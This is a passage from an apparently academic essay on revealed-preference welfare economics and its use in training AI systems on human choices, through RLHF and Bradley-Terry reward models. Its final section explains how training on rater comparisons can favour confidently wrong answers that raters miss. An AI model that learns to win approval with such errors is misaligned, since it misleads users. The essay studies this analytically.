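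One clear advantage of choices is that Ruth has a reason to make them carefully. If she misjudges the flat, she loses £50 a month, whereas she loses nothing by answering a survey carelessly. Choices can't show how one person's welfare compares with another's, and Kimball and Willis warn that happiness data do not remove that difficulty. Both kinds of evidence need assumptions, and which assumptions are safer depends on the case. I would trust Ruth's purchases over a survey about the price of milk, but I would be much less sure about a decision she made once and in distress.

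Surveys can be most useful where a choice is itself in dispute. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend comparing people who face different situations, not people who choose differently in the same one. If non-smokers report being happier than smokers, that may only be because different kinds of people take up smoking. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan instead used statistical methods to identify people who were likely to smoke, and found that they were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. This doesn't prove that the tax is good for them, since the result depends on how well the study separated the effect of the tax from other differences between places. But it gives economists some evidence on a question where smokers' purchases conflict with their wish to stop. Kőszegi and Rabin judge such a measure by whether it improves on the intuitions economists already rely on, so it doesn't have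 to be good enough to replace choices.

Daniel Benjamin and co-authors asked the same people what they would choose and what they expected to make them happier, and found that the answers can differ. Bernheim and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people often reject happiness or life satisfaction as the sole standard when they choose. Their own experiment supports this conclusion, since other feelings helped predict participants' choices even after the researchers accounted for happiness and satisfaction.

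This is evidence against treating a happiness score as a complete measure of what people want, but weaker evidence about what is good for them. Someone who takes a stressful job that she expects to make her less happy may care about something besides happiness, or may be mistaken about what is good for her. The comparison also does not set surveys against choices in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense, because what a person *says* she would choose is itself a survey answer.

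### A machine that chooses

Anyone who uses choice data to measure welfare must first decide whose choices count. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Burkhard Schipper imagines a closed box that takes x when it could have taken y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, whatever is inside is better off with x. If the box then turns out to contain a machine, Schipper thinks most economists would feel tricked, because they did not mean to ascribe welfare to a machine.

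Observing more choices would not have revealed the trick. Suppose the kiosk can offer any combination of pasty, salad and soup. There are seven possible menus, counting those with a single item, so a machine needs only a list of seven answers to choose exactly as Ruth does. A finite list is enough for any finite set of options. A clever question may expose a particular machine. For example, a machine that checks numbers one by one for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will never stop, while Ruth can see that there isn't one and bet accordingly. But another machine could have the right bet on its list.

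Schipper also uses the theory of computation to show that no general procedure can decide, for every possible machine, whether its choices satisfy a given set of consistent axioms. This seems less damaging to the choice standard than the list of seven answers. The result depends on machines that may run for ever without choosing anything, and it no longer holds if they have to answer by a deadline, though the theory of choice doesn't specify one. As Schipper acknowledges, the result also applies to procedures that inspect the machine's program, so it isn't a weakness specific to evidence from choices.

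Gul and Pesendorfer could restrict their definition to human beings. An economist could then easily check whether a chooser was human, but would need evidence other than choices to do so. Or they could accept that the machine is "better off" in their technical sense, since Hausman allows that robots can have preferences. But nobody would think a council had a reason to spend money on the machine's pasty, so something besides consistent choice must explain why Ruth's lunch matters and the machine's does not.

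The example is no longer entirely imaginary. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, choose between pairs of tasks and then do the ones they chose. Many of the models picked the shorter task more often when the work was tedious, such as converting numbers into Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones were less likely to make circular choices, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A. By the choice standard, a model that consistently picks the shorter list of numerals is better off with it.

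Wang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion or discuss Schipper's argument. They say that preferences may support claims about the welfare of AI systems, but they use "preference" only to mean a stable disposition to choose, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences or moral status. This leaves open whether a shorter list is good for the model, a question that the model's choices would already settle under the choice standard.

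## Do people's choices serve their own interests?

A machine can choose consistently even if nothing is good or bad for it, but people have interests, and how well their choices serve those interests is partly a question of fact. Bernheim gives three possible reasons for deferring to people's choices: the choices may be a good guide to well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect in its own right. Experiments can test the first reason. They can test the second only by comparing people with whoever would decide for them, and they can't test the third.

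### Consistency and wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, asked 1,182 adults in the Netherlands to divide points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The exchange rate between the accounts varied. In one round, for example, a person could have 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or a mixture, giving up two points in the first for each point in the second. At the end, a computer picked one round at random and paid €0.25 a point.

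These choices were made from budgets, so economists can check them against GARP. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881 on Afriat's efficiency index, which amounts to wasting about 12 per cent of the budget. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version. Dutch participants with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, and older participants scored 5.1 points below younger ones.

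Choi and colleagues then compared the non-pension wealth of 517 households. Households in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher had about 18 per cent more wealth than others with similar income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding measures of past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan hardly changed the estimate.

A defender of the choice standard can reply that wealth isn't the same as welfare. Someone who cares little about money might save little and click carelessly through a task that pays at most €25, without being worse off for either. The extra measures make this less likely but don't rule it out, because none of them records how much people want to be wealthy. The main estimate also leaves out 74 households with negative wealth, whose decisions would be especially useful to know about.

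The defender can also object to treating the score as a trait of the person. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested people more than once, or compared two halves of the same person's decisions, in data from more than 1,600 participants. For the Dutch experiment, the agreement between the halves was 0.503, on a scale where 1 is perfect and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. They think agreement is low mainly because people differ little from one another, not because the tests contain a lot of error. An unreliable score usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so low reliability doesn't account for the link with wealth. But it would be rash to use one such test to decide whose choices an adviser may overrule.

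*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* compared how 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain chose in a similar task with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average index was almost identical in the two settings, at 0.941 and 0.946, but a person's score in one did not predict their score in the other. The researchers also shuffled each person's spending shares at random between rounds of the task or months of purchases. In the experiment, 77 per cent of people were clearly more consistent than their own shuffled choices, compared with only 23 per cent in the supermarket.

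This is a problem for anyone who trusts people's purchases of familiar food, but the result may be partly due to how the data were grouped. The researchers treated all meat as one good and all vegetables as another, and added up each month's purchases, so a customer who bought a better cut of meat for a festival could look inconsistent. They also found that consistency in the supermarket varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. The study doesn't show that customers bought the wrong food, but it is evidence against the idea that consistency is a single ability that people carry from one setting to another.

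A perfect score doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. In the round described above, someone who puts everything in the second account has an even chance of 50 points, when she could have had the same chance of 100. If she does this in every round, whatever the exchange rate, she satisfies GARP perfectly. Twenty-nine of the Dutch participants put everything in the same account nearly every time.

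Choi and colleagues looked for milder versions by adding a mirror image of each decision, with the two accounts swapped. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, swapping them should make no difference to anyone who cares only about the money. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733, which suggests that people often put more points into the account where points cost more, a choice that no attitude to risk can justify. A defender would have to say that participants liked one account for its own sake, which is hard to believe, or that they misunderstood the task, in which case Bernheim's definition of a mistake could apply.

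### Would people rather be consistent?

An economist who calls Ruth's contradictions mistakes is holding her to a standard she may not accept. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which standards they wanted to meet, by offering them rules that could make some of their choices for them. Under the rule of transitivity, for instance, someone who picks lottery A over B and B over C automatically gets A instead of C. Participants who turned the rule down would make that last choice themselves. All participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw any conflicts between their rules and their choices, and could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

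About 85 per cent of participants accepted the standard rules. Only about 10 per cent accepted deliberately unappealing opposites, such as a rule that gives C to someone who picks A over B and B over C, so people weren't simply agreeing to every rule they were shown. But those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When participants saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent. In just over a third of cases they changed neither.

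Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that a revised choice is still a choice, so an economist can respect it and still use choice as the standard of welfare. That's true, but they would be conceding that the first choice was poor evidence of what the person wanted. They would also need a reason to favor the revised choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reason is that people know more when they revise, because they can see the rule and the choices that break it side by side.

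If participants changed their choices only to look consistent, they should have been as willing to change them to fit an opposite rule they had accepted. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found a clear difference in willingness for only two of the six rules, transitivity and contraction consistency (which they call independence of irrelevant alternatives). They then ran a new experiment on contraction consistency with 451 Americans and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller.

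For the other rules they found no such difference. One was the independence rule for gambles, which Beck illustrated with coin tosses for coffee and tea. In an online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people changed their choices to fit this rule in 31 per cent of cases, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they break the more complicated rules. A defender can say instead that people understand this rule and don't want to follow it. In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse gave people the statistician Leonard Savage's arguments for the rule, and people went on breaking it. That makes confusion a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people may not have followed the arguments either.

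The comparisons for single rules are based on small numbers of people, because so few accepted the opposites. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tested whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose. Still, the two rules that survived are the ones an observer needs to recover a ranking from single choices. People seem to want the kind of ranking that revealed preference theory describes, even when their first choices don't fit one.

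### Options that lose in every outcome

Ruth would be no worse off for breaking a rule if nothing came of it, but some choices cost money whatever happens next. Suppose her employer offers two health insurance plans that differ only in price and in how much she pays towards her own treatment. The first costs £1,600 a year and she pays the first £500 of any bills. The second costs £1,000 and she pays the first £1,000. If she stays well, the first plan costs her £600 more. If she is seriously ill, she pays £2,100 under the first plan and £2,000 under the second. The second plan is at least £100 cheaper however much treatment she needs, so neither fearing nor expecting illness is a reason to buy the first. Economists say the second plan *dominates* the first.

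Choi and colleagues cite several studies of company records in which customers forgo money in this way. In 2009, Agarwal and co-authors found dominated choices in people's use of credit, especially in balance transfers between credit cards. Younger and older customers made such choices more often than middle-aged ones. Other researchers have found costly choices of phone contracts, workplace savings, health insurance and cars.

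A defender can explain cases like these by the effort of thinking, though not by unusual tastes. If comparing the plans would take Ruth a whole evening, she may reasonably pay £100 to avoid it. This defence weakens as the loss grows and the comparison gets easier. Even if Ruth was right to skip the comparison, an economist shouldn't infer that she is better off with the first plan than with the second, because she never chose between them knowing what each would cost.

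Studies of this kind also cover only a small part of each person's life. Choi and colleagues point out that the records of one credit card can't show whether a bad transfer was an isolated mistake or part of a general difficulty with money.

### Do contradictions cost anything?

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) argue in *As-If Behavioral Economics* that behavioural economists have documented many departures from the axioms but produced almost no evidence that these departures make people poorer, unhappier or less healthy. They object that behavioural economists, like the economists they criticize, assume that the axioms define good decisions. Berg and Gigerenzer would instead judge a way of deciding by how well it suits the situation in which someone uses it.

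The usual argument that contradictory choices harm people is that a trader could exploit them. When Tom contradicted himself over bread and milk, he spent £10 each week on a bundle that would have cost £8 at the other week's prices. A trader who could deal at both sets of prices could buy each bundle for £8 and sell it to Tom for £10, making £4 from the £20 he spent. But no trader does this to Tom, and his contradiction may not have harmed him if he enjoyed both weeks' breakfasts equally.

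The Dutch study came after Berg and Gigerenzer's paper and supplies some of the evidence they found missing, though it's a correlation from one country. Dominated choices are better evidence that people lose money, but they don't refute the complaint about the axioms. Ruth could pick the more expensive insurance plan every year without contradicting herself. Someone looking for harmful choices should therefore look for cases where people pick bad options, whether or not they do so consistently.

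Consistent choices do not always come from careful thought. The supermarket study cites an experiment by de Clippel and co-authors (2024) in which people whose choices fit a utility function were often following simple rules of thumb. Berg and Gigerenzer would not see that as a defect if the rules worked.

### Temptation and other people

Tom turns down £10 on Monday but takes it on Friday. His reversal alone doesn't show whether he is giving in to temptation or has a good reason to take the money, such as a boiler that broke down on Thursday. Dean and Sautmann argued in 2021 that choices between earlier and later money may reflect financial shocks and tight budgets rather than how patient people are.

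Changing circumstances don't explain a wish for commitment as easily. Someone who expects only that his circumstances may change should want to keep his options open. The students in Ariely and Wertenbroch's study who set themselves deadlines gave up options, so at least some of them must have expected to put off work they wanted to do. Their choice to set deadlines is therefore a reason to doubt that all their choices serve their interests, though it doesn't settle which ones to respect.

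People's choices can also mislead an observer when they depend on what everyone else is doing. Suppose Ruth's colleagues arrange their lunches on an app that she finds a nuisance. Being on the app with them is worth 3 to her, being off it alone is worth 0, and having nobody on it, so that they all talk to each other instead, is worth 5. She opens the app every day, though she would gain 2 if it closed down. An economist who asks what it would take to make her quit while her colleagues stay will get the answer 3, and he may report that the app makes her better off by that amount.

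Ruth makes no mistake and has no trouble with self-control. She picks the better of her two options. A defender can say that the economist's report never followed from the choice standard, because Ruth never chose between a world with the app and one without it. She would vote to close the app if she could. This answer defends the standard, but it means that a complete record of how much people use something can't show whether they are glad it exists.

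### How to recognise a bad choice

An adviser has to know that a choice was bad before overruling it. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to identify bad choices, using experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. Economists can check whether people misunderstood their options, ask how confident they are in their choice, or look for the same pattern of behaviour in a similar task that has an objectively best answer.

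One pattern they studied is the *common ratio effect*. Suppose Ruth prefers a guaranteed £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £40, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of £40 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. The second pair of options is the same as the first, except that the chances of winning are divided by four. The independence rule therefore implies that she should prefer the £30 gamble in the second pair. Her choices could be an error or reflect a special liking for certainty.

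The methods gave conflicting results. Checks for misunderstanding gave no sign that choices that fit the pattern were errors, but the comparison with similar tasks implied that they were. Low confidence was more common among people who did *not* show the pattern, so judging by confidence, those people had chosen badly.

Bernheim and colleagues found problems with the two broader methods. Participants often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally, not because they thought they had chosen wrongly. This weakens a 2025 study by Enke and co-authors, who relied partly on low confidence to argue that a certain kind of impatience over money is a mistake. The comparison method was unreliable because some people mistook the similar, riskless tasks for gambles. The pattern was much weaker among people who understood that there was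 no risk. Checking for misunderstanding was more trustworthy, but it missed a substantial share of the objectively bad choices.

An adviser who uses only the trustworthy method will therefore leave many bad choices alone. Bernheim and colleagues think this is the better way to err, since overruling a freely made choice should require a high standard of proof.

### Who would choose better?

Economists have long known that people sometimes choose badly. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, quotes Frank Taussig, who wrote in 1912 that people often buy things that are harmful in the end. Taussig still concluded that "we must accept the consumer as the final judge" because, he argued, paying for something proves that it fills a want. This argument doesn't show that anyone else would judge worse, which a defense of choice based on results needs to show.

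Bernheim and colleagues call a person's choice *improvable* if a planner would choose differently, given the same information as the person, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to find the best option. No official meets that standard, because an official may know more about insurance than Ruth does but usually knows less about what she wants.

Officials probably also share the faults they would correct. In the Dutch experiment, people with less education scored only 2.6 points below people with more, while the average participant fell 12 points short of perfect consistency, so education would not have prevented most of an official's contradictions. The supermarket results suggest that someone who decides well about money may not decide well about food. An official could do better by specialising and taking more time, but Ruth might do as well with the same training and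 time.

The case for deferring to people's choices is weakest when others can identify a better option without knowing their tastes. If one insurance plan always costs more, Ruth's employer can tell that it is worse for her knowing only that she would rather keep her money. The employer can withdraw that plan or show the two plans' total costs side by side on the form. Showing the costs has an advantage for anyone who takes choices seriously, because if Ruth still picks the more expensive plan, she may have a reason that the employer has missed.

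### Which choices to rely on

Ruth's weekly shopping is good evidence of what she likes to eat, because she buys the same few things repeatedly and finds out by the evening whether she likes them. Any single purchase may reflect a discount or tiredness, so an economist should put more weight on what she buys over several months. Because supermarket records show some inconsistency, economists should be cautious about small differences, such as whether she slightly prefers one vegetable to another, but they have little reason to doubt that she is better off with food she keeps buying than with food she tried once and never bought again.

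She learns much less from experience about her insurance and her pension. She sees what her insurance plan cost this year but not what the other one would have cost, and by the time she learns whether she saved enough for retirement, it is too late to save more. She could repeat a bad choice for twenty years without noticing. Whether she understood the options therefore matters a great deal, and a choice she made after someone explained them is better evidence of her interests than the twenty before it.

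Even with practice and quick feedback, people's choices don't always serve their interests. A smoker feels the benefit of a cigarette within seconds but learns only decades later what smoking has done to his lungs. His purchases are good evidence that he wants to smoke when he buys cigarettes, and much weaker evidence that smoking is good for him.

For gambles, the evidence supports neither side strongly. People break the independence rule, and economists can't yet tell whether they are confused or disagree with it. Without knowing which, an adviser has no good grounds for choosing on their behalf or for claiming that their choices show what is best for them.

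## The case for training AI systems on choice data

An official who chose Ruth's insurance for her would need to know what she wants. The developers of an AI system face the same problem with millions of users they will never meet, because they must decide what counts as a good answer before they can train the system to give one. Most rely on choices. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose between two of the system's answers to the same request. Developers then pool these choices and train the system on them, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

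### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a system has written two recipes for lentil soup, A and B. The developers show both to many people and record which one each person picks. They then fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score r. They usually assume that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

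This is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Equal scores imply an even split, and A's share approaches 100 per cent as its lead grows. Developers use the formula in reverse, to calculate scores from shares. If people choose A 80 per cent of the time, A's score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If they choose it 90 per cent of the time, the difference is about 2.20.

The gap is the same whether people picked A because it was accurate, because it was short or because it flattered them. It also doesn't show whether people agree. The gap is 1.39 if each person picks A four times out of five, and also if four people in five always pick A and the fifth always picks B.

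The model also predicts choices that nobody has made. If people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, A's score is 2.77 higher than C's, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C 94 per cent of the time. But suppose people choose C over A 80 per cent of the time, so that their choices go in a circle. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, and the model predicts an even split for every pair, although people chose one answer 80 per cent of the time in each. A reward model can be fitted to somewhat inconsistent choices, but, like a utility function, it represents them well only if they roughly fit a single ranking.

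Unlike gaps on an ordinal scale, these gaps measure how reliably people choose one answer over another, which may differ from how much better it is for them. Almost everyone would take £10 over £9, so the gap would be large even though a pound makes little difference to most people's lives. If people split evenly between two careers, there would be no gap, even though each person might have a great deal at stake.

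Developers then train the system to produce answers that score well, though some methods skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts economists, who mostly try to infer people's objectives from data, with reinforcement learning researchers, who usually take an objective as given and look for the best way to pursue it. Training on human choices combines the two tasks. A developer who misjudges what people want builds a system that acts on the error, whereas an economist would produce a mistaken estimate.

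### The argument from mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer's position suggests a good argument for training AI systems on choices, though they did not write about this use. Suppose users often ask a chatbot how to make pasties. A developer who cares most about health might train it to add a warning about salt, and one who cares most about enjoyment might train it to suggest more butter. Either developer would be deciding what is good for other people. A developer who trains on choices can avoid that decision and let people pick the answers they want.

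Thoma (2020) credits orthodox welfare economics with "epistemic humility" about other people's interests, because it derives their preferences from observed choices. A company training an AI system needs this humility more than a doctor who has met the patient, because the company hasn't met its users, who differ in religion, health and income.

The obvious alternatives to training on choices are not clearly better. A developer could train the system to make people happy, but even Hausman, who rejects the choice standard, argues in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010) that economists should not replace preference satisfaction with happiness. He considers happiness too ambiguous and the objections to identifying it with welfare too serious. This supports a training target based on preferences, though he treats choices only as evidence of preferences.

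Choices also leave records that other people can check. If a company claims that people prefer its new version, a regulator with the records can refit the scores or show the same answers to a new group. It is much less clear how anyone would check a claim that the new version makes people wiser. Gul and Pesendorfer saw a similar advantage in claims about smokers' welfare that smokers' choices could refute. For AI systems, the advantage depends on companies letting outsiders see the records.

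Finally, people can choose between two answers without being able to explain what they want.

### Showing and telling

Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this last advantage in *Should I State or Should I Show?* They describe a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have turned down but didn't think to rule out.

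In Ellis and Huang's online experiment, 267 adults in the United States each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. While they could still look at those choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them later. They then made their own choices in 13 new, similar pairs. The researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 either a participant's 13 earlier choices or her instructions, and compared its choices in the new pairs with hers.

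Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because their bonus could depend on a lottery the AI picked using their responses to either one. They did not know their later choices would serve as the test, so they had no reason to make those choices match what they had done or written before.

| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
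| Her choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions the AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

Choices beat instructions by a statistically clear but small margin of less than half a question in 13. The margin looks larger when compared with the gains over the AI's score without any information about the person. That score was 65 per cent, and instructions added about six points to it while choices added about nine. Just two choices from the harder pairs, or from pairs designed to reveal patterns such as the common ratio effect, were enough to match the instructions.

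Participants' instructions seem to have left out information that words could have conveyed. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's choices, it did about as well using those instructions as using the choices themselves. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for those people wrote. Ellis and Huang got similar main results with GPT-5.4, but the instructions that model wrote were no more useful than the participants' own.

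Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants and instructions for 28 per cent, and the two did equally well for the rest. The two did not differ significantly among people who showed none of the patterns that conflict with the standard theory of choice under risk. Participants could show up to four such patterns, and each one lowered the accuracy of instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of choices by 2.6.

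People were also poor at judging which source would serve them better. Before the second round, they had to decide whether an agent should use their choices or their instructions. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate source, which is not significantly better than chance. A developer who lets users pick the source will therefore often get the less accurate one.

The experiment used participants' own later choices as the correct answers. This is a fair test of prediction, and a defender of the choice standard will also accept it as a test of what is good for the participants. But suppose one participant, Tom, writes "always take the higher average payment" and then breaks his rule in both rounds. An agent that copies his choices will score higher than one that follows his rule, although he might prefer the rule if someone showed him the conflict. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment,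 people who saw such conflicts changed their choice more often than they gave up the rule. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices differ, for instance because of a bias towards immediate rewards.

Training an AI on choices spares developers many judgements about what is good for users, but they still have to decide what it should do when a user's written instructions conflict with her past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries and the AI had both, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang think this fits differences in how the two companies train their models. If so, the companies have partly settled how much a user's words count against her past choices, whether or not they meant to.

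### Who chooses, and over what?

The participants in that experiment chose lotteries that could pay them, and the AI then chose for the same people. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare fits this situation because it ranks what the chooser will get and implies nothing about what is better for anyone else.

Much of the data developers could train on is different. The table applies the definition to four kinds of record. Gul and Pesendorfer did not consider these cases, so the last column is an inference from what they wrote about smokers and shoppers.

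| Record | Who chooses | What the choice is between | Does it show what is better for the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | A rater | Marking A or B as the better answer for someone else | No |
| Thumbs-up | The user | Pressing a button or not, after getting the answer | No |
| Click | The user | The items on the screen, as they appear to her | Yes, for those items |
| Viewing time | The user | Carrying on or stopping, at each moment | Only for each moment |

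Suppose a company pays Meera by the hour to compare answers, and one pair responds to a man's question about his sore knee. She marks A as better. Her own knees are fine, and her pay is the same whichever she picks. Under the revealed-preference definition of welfare, she is better off marking A than marking B, but we can't infer from her choice which answer is better for the man.

A defender could say that Meera marked the answer she would want in the user's place. Her mark is then a prediction of the user's choice, which the developer can test by offering the user both answers. Until the developer runs that test, the mark is her opinion about what is good for the user, though it may be an excellent one, especially if she is a physiotherapist. A developer who relies on it can't claim to have avoided deciding what is good for users, because he has left that decision to Meera and to whoever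 told her what to look for.

Thumbs-up ratings come from the users themselves, but they are not choices between answers. Ruth already has her answer when she presses the button, and pressing it doesn't get her a different one. Dietrich and List quote the economist John Harsanyi, who wrote in 1955 that people's choices and their expressions of satisfaction are our two indicators of how much they value a situation. A thumbs-up is an expression of satisfaction, closer to a survey answer, which Gul and Pesendorfer exclude, than to a purchase.

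Ruth may also press the button to influence how the system answers in future. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that people who can affect a system's training may misreport their preferences to steer it toward the answers they prefer. If Ruth likes short answers and suspects that most users like long ones, she might give a thumbs-down to a long answer that she found useful. The definition would apply if the screen instead showed her two answers, she read both, and she could continue with only one.

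Clicks fit the definition best. If Ruth clicks on a video about otters when two others are on the screen, she is choosing for herself and gets what she chose, much as she does at the kiosk. The definition implies that she is better off with that video than with the other two. But she chose based on the titles, and the video may not match its title. As with Sam's wasabi, an observer has to describe the options as she saw them.

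Viewing time is harder to interpret. If Ruth watches for 40 minutes, she has repeatedly chosen to continue, but she has never chosen 40 minutes over ten. Tom's case shows why this matters. He ended up with £11 by deciding day by day, but he would have chosen £80 if he could have committed himself on Monday. Time also can't be used to compare different kinds of content. Ruth may leave a recipe after two minutes because she has found what she needed, and then half-watch a long video. A system that learned to maximize minutes would favour the video, though she never chose it over the recipe.

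Gul and Pesendorfer's own model of temptation suggests that developers who take the mindless position seriously should record how users choose to shape their later options, as well as what users do most. Suppose Ruth sets a limit in the morning on how long she can watch videos that evening, or pays for a version that doesn't start the next video automatically. By Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, she is better off with the restriction, and nobody could learn this from her evening clicks alone.

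### One system for many users

Even when one user's record shows what is better for that user, developers have to combine it with other users' records. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer accept a very thin welfare economics, "revealed-preference Paretianism". It assesses institutions and outcomes only by whether they are Pareto efficient, given the preferences people's choices reveal.

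Suppose four users in five would always choose long answers and the fifth would always choose short ones. Long answers score 1.39 higher, so a single system trained to score well will give everybody long answers. Switching from short answers to long ones makes most users better off and the rest worse off, so neither that switch nor its reverse is a Pareto improvement. Following the majority may be sensible, but the definition of individual welfare provides no reason to do it. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that the standard training method largely leaves this question unaddressed, and they cite research showing that it can give minority groups too little weight.

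One approach estimates a separate utility function for each person and takes a weighted sum. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of a person's utility differences depends on how reliably that person chooses. Suppose Tom picks the long answer 99 per cent of the time and Ruth picks the short one 80 per cent of the time. The formula gives Tom a utility gap of 4.60 and Ruth a gap of 1.39, so with equal weights the long answer has the higher total. Tom may care more about length than Ruth does, or he may just click the wrong answer less often, but the formula gives the same gap in either case. Adding these numbers requires comparing different people's utilities, which Robbins thought nobody could do.

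Wojtowicz and colleagues also study rules that don't rely on these sizes. For each request, people could vote on which of two answers the system should give, with each vote counting only for its direction. Or the system could follow the preferences of one randomly chosen person. Under either rule, nobody gains by misreporting what they want.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by fitting a system to each user separately, as Ellis and Huang did with their agents. If Ruth gets short answers and Tom gets long ones, both get what they would choose. The mindless position supports this use of choice data most clearly. Separate fitting doesn't help when one decision affects several people. One example from Wojtowicz and colleagues is the allocation of donated kidneys. Patients waiting for the same kidney can't each have it allocated by the rule they prefer.

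### When recommendations match

Suppose a developer fits an assistant to Ruth alone, and it keeps recommending what she would have chosen. Kops and Tsakas (2026) show in *Choice via AI* that its ranking of the options may still differ from hers. In their model, an assistant can misinterpret a menu. For example, someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization might get one from a political science journal, because the assistant interprets "economics" too broadly.

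Kops and Tsakas write I(S) for the options that the assistant takes menu S to contain. The assistant recommends the option in I(S) that it ranks highest. Their only assumption about its interpretations is that adding options to a menu never removes anything from I(S).

Suppose Ruth ranks the pasty above the salad and the salad above the soup. The assistant also ranks the pasty above the salad, but it always mistakes soup for salad. If the kiosk has a pasty and soup, the assistant treats the options as a pasty and a salad, and recommends the pasty. If the kiosk has salad and soup, it treats both as salad and recommends that. Whenever there are two or more items, it recommends what Ruth would choose. It goes wrong only when soup is the only item, because it recommends salad, which isn't available.

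The assistant never considers soup, so it would make the same recommendations whether it ranked soup last, as Ruth does, or first. Kops and Tsakas suggest that developers can correct misinterpretations with more training. Teaching the assistant what soup is would help if it ranked soup last. If it ranked soup first, it would start recommending soup from every menu that included it, and its recommendations would be worse for Ruth than before the training.

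A developer can recover the whole ranking from the assistant's recommendations only if the assistant's interpretations satisfy a stricter condition, *double monotonicity*. Under this condition, I(S) is contained in I(T) exactly when S is contained in T. The assistant can still swap options, such as by mistaking soup for salad and salad for soup, but it can't treat two options as the same one. Every option then affects some recommendation, though the assistant may still recommend things that are not on the menu.

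Kops and Tsakas rule out such swaps by also requiring that interpreting a menu twice gives the same result as interpreting it once. The assistant then interprets every menu correctly. They prove that recommendations fit such an assistant exactly when they satisfy WARP. If the assistant only has to recommend something on the menu, and its interpretations can otherwise vary freely from one menu to the next, its recommendations reveal nothing about its ranking.

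Under Gul and Pesendorfer's test, two assistants differ in a way that matters to an economist only if they would make different recommendations from some menu, before or after further training. The two versions of Ruth's assistant do differ in this way, because one would recommend soup once it could recognise soup. But a developer sees recommendations from only a small share of the possible menus, so agreement on those menus suggests, but does not prove, that two assistants would agree on the rest.

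WARP doesn't guarantee that the assistant's recommendations agree with Ruth's ranking either, because recommendations based on the reverse of her ranking would also satisfy it. The developer could recover the reversed ranking from those recommendations, but would need Ruth's own choices to discover that it was reversed.

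## What the critics' objections mean for AI trained on choices

A developer who checks an assistant against Ruth's choices assumes that those choices show what she wants. Critics of revealed preference attacked that assumption in economics, and we can use their objections to predict how a system trained on choices will go wrong.

### Errors that raters miss

When Ruth bought a pasty because she thought the salads had sold out, an observer wrongly concluded that she preferred pasties. Raters can mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose an AI system has written two answers to a question about a medicine, and one gives the wrong dose but sounds more confident. Seven raters in ten miss the error and choose the wrong answer 80 per cent of the time. The other three notice it and choose the wrong answer only 10 per cent of the time. Its overall share is

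0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

The wrong answer wins 59 per cent of the comparisons, so it scores higher by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. If all the raters had noticed the error, the wrong answer would have scored 2.20 lower than the right one. Hiring more raters like these doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 59 per cent more precise. The right answer scores higher only if more than about 43 per cent of raters notice the error. Training on these scores therefore favours errors that raters tend to miss.

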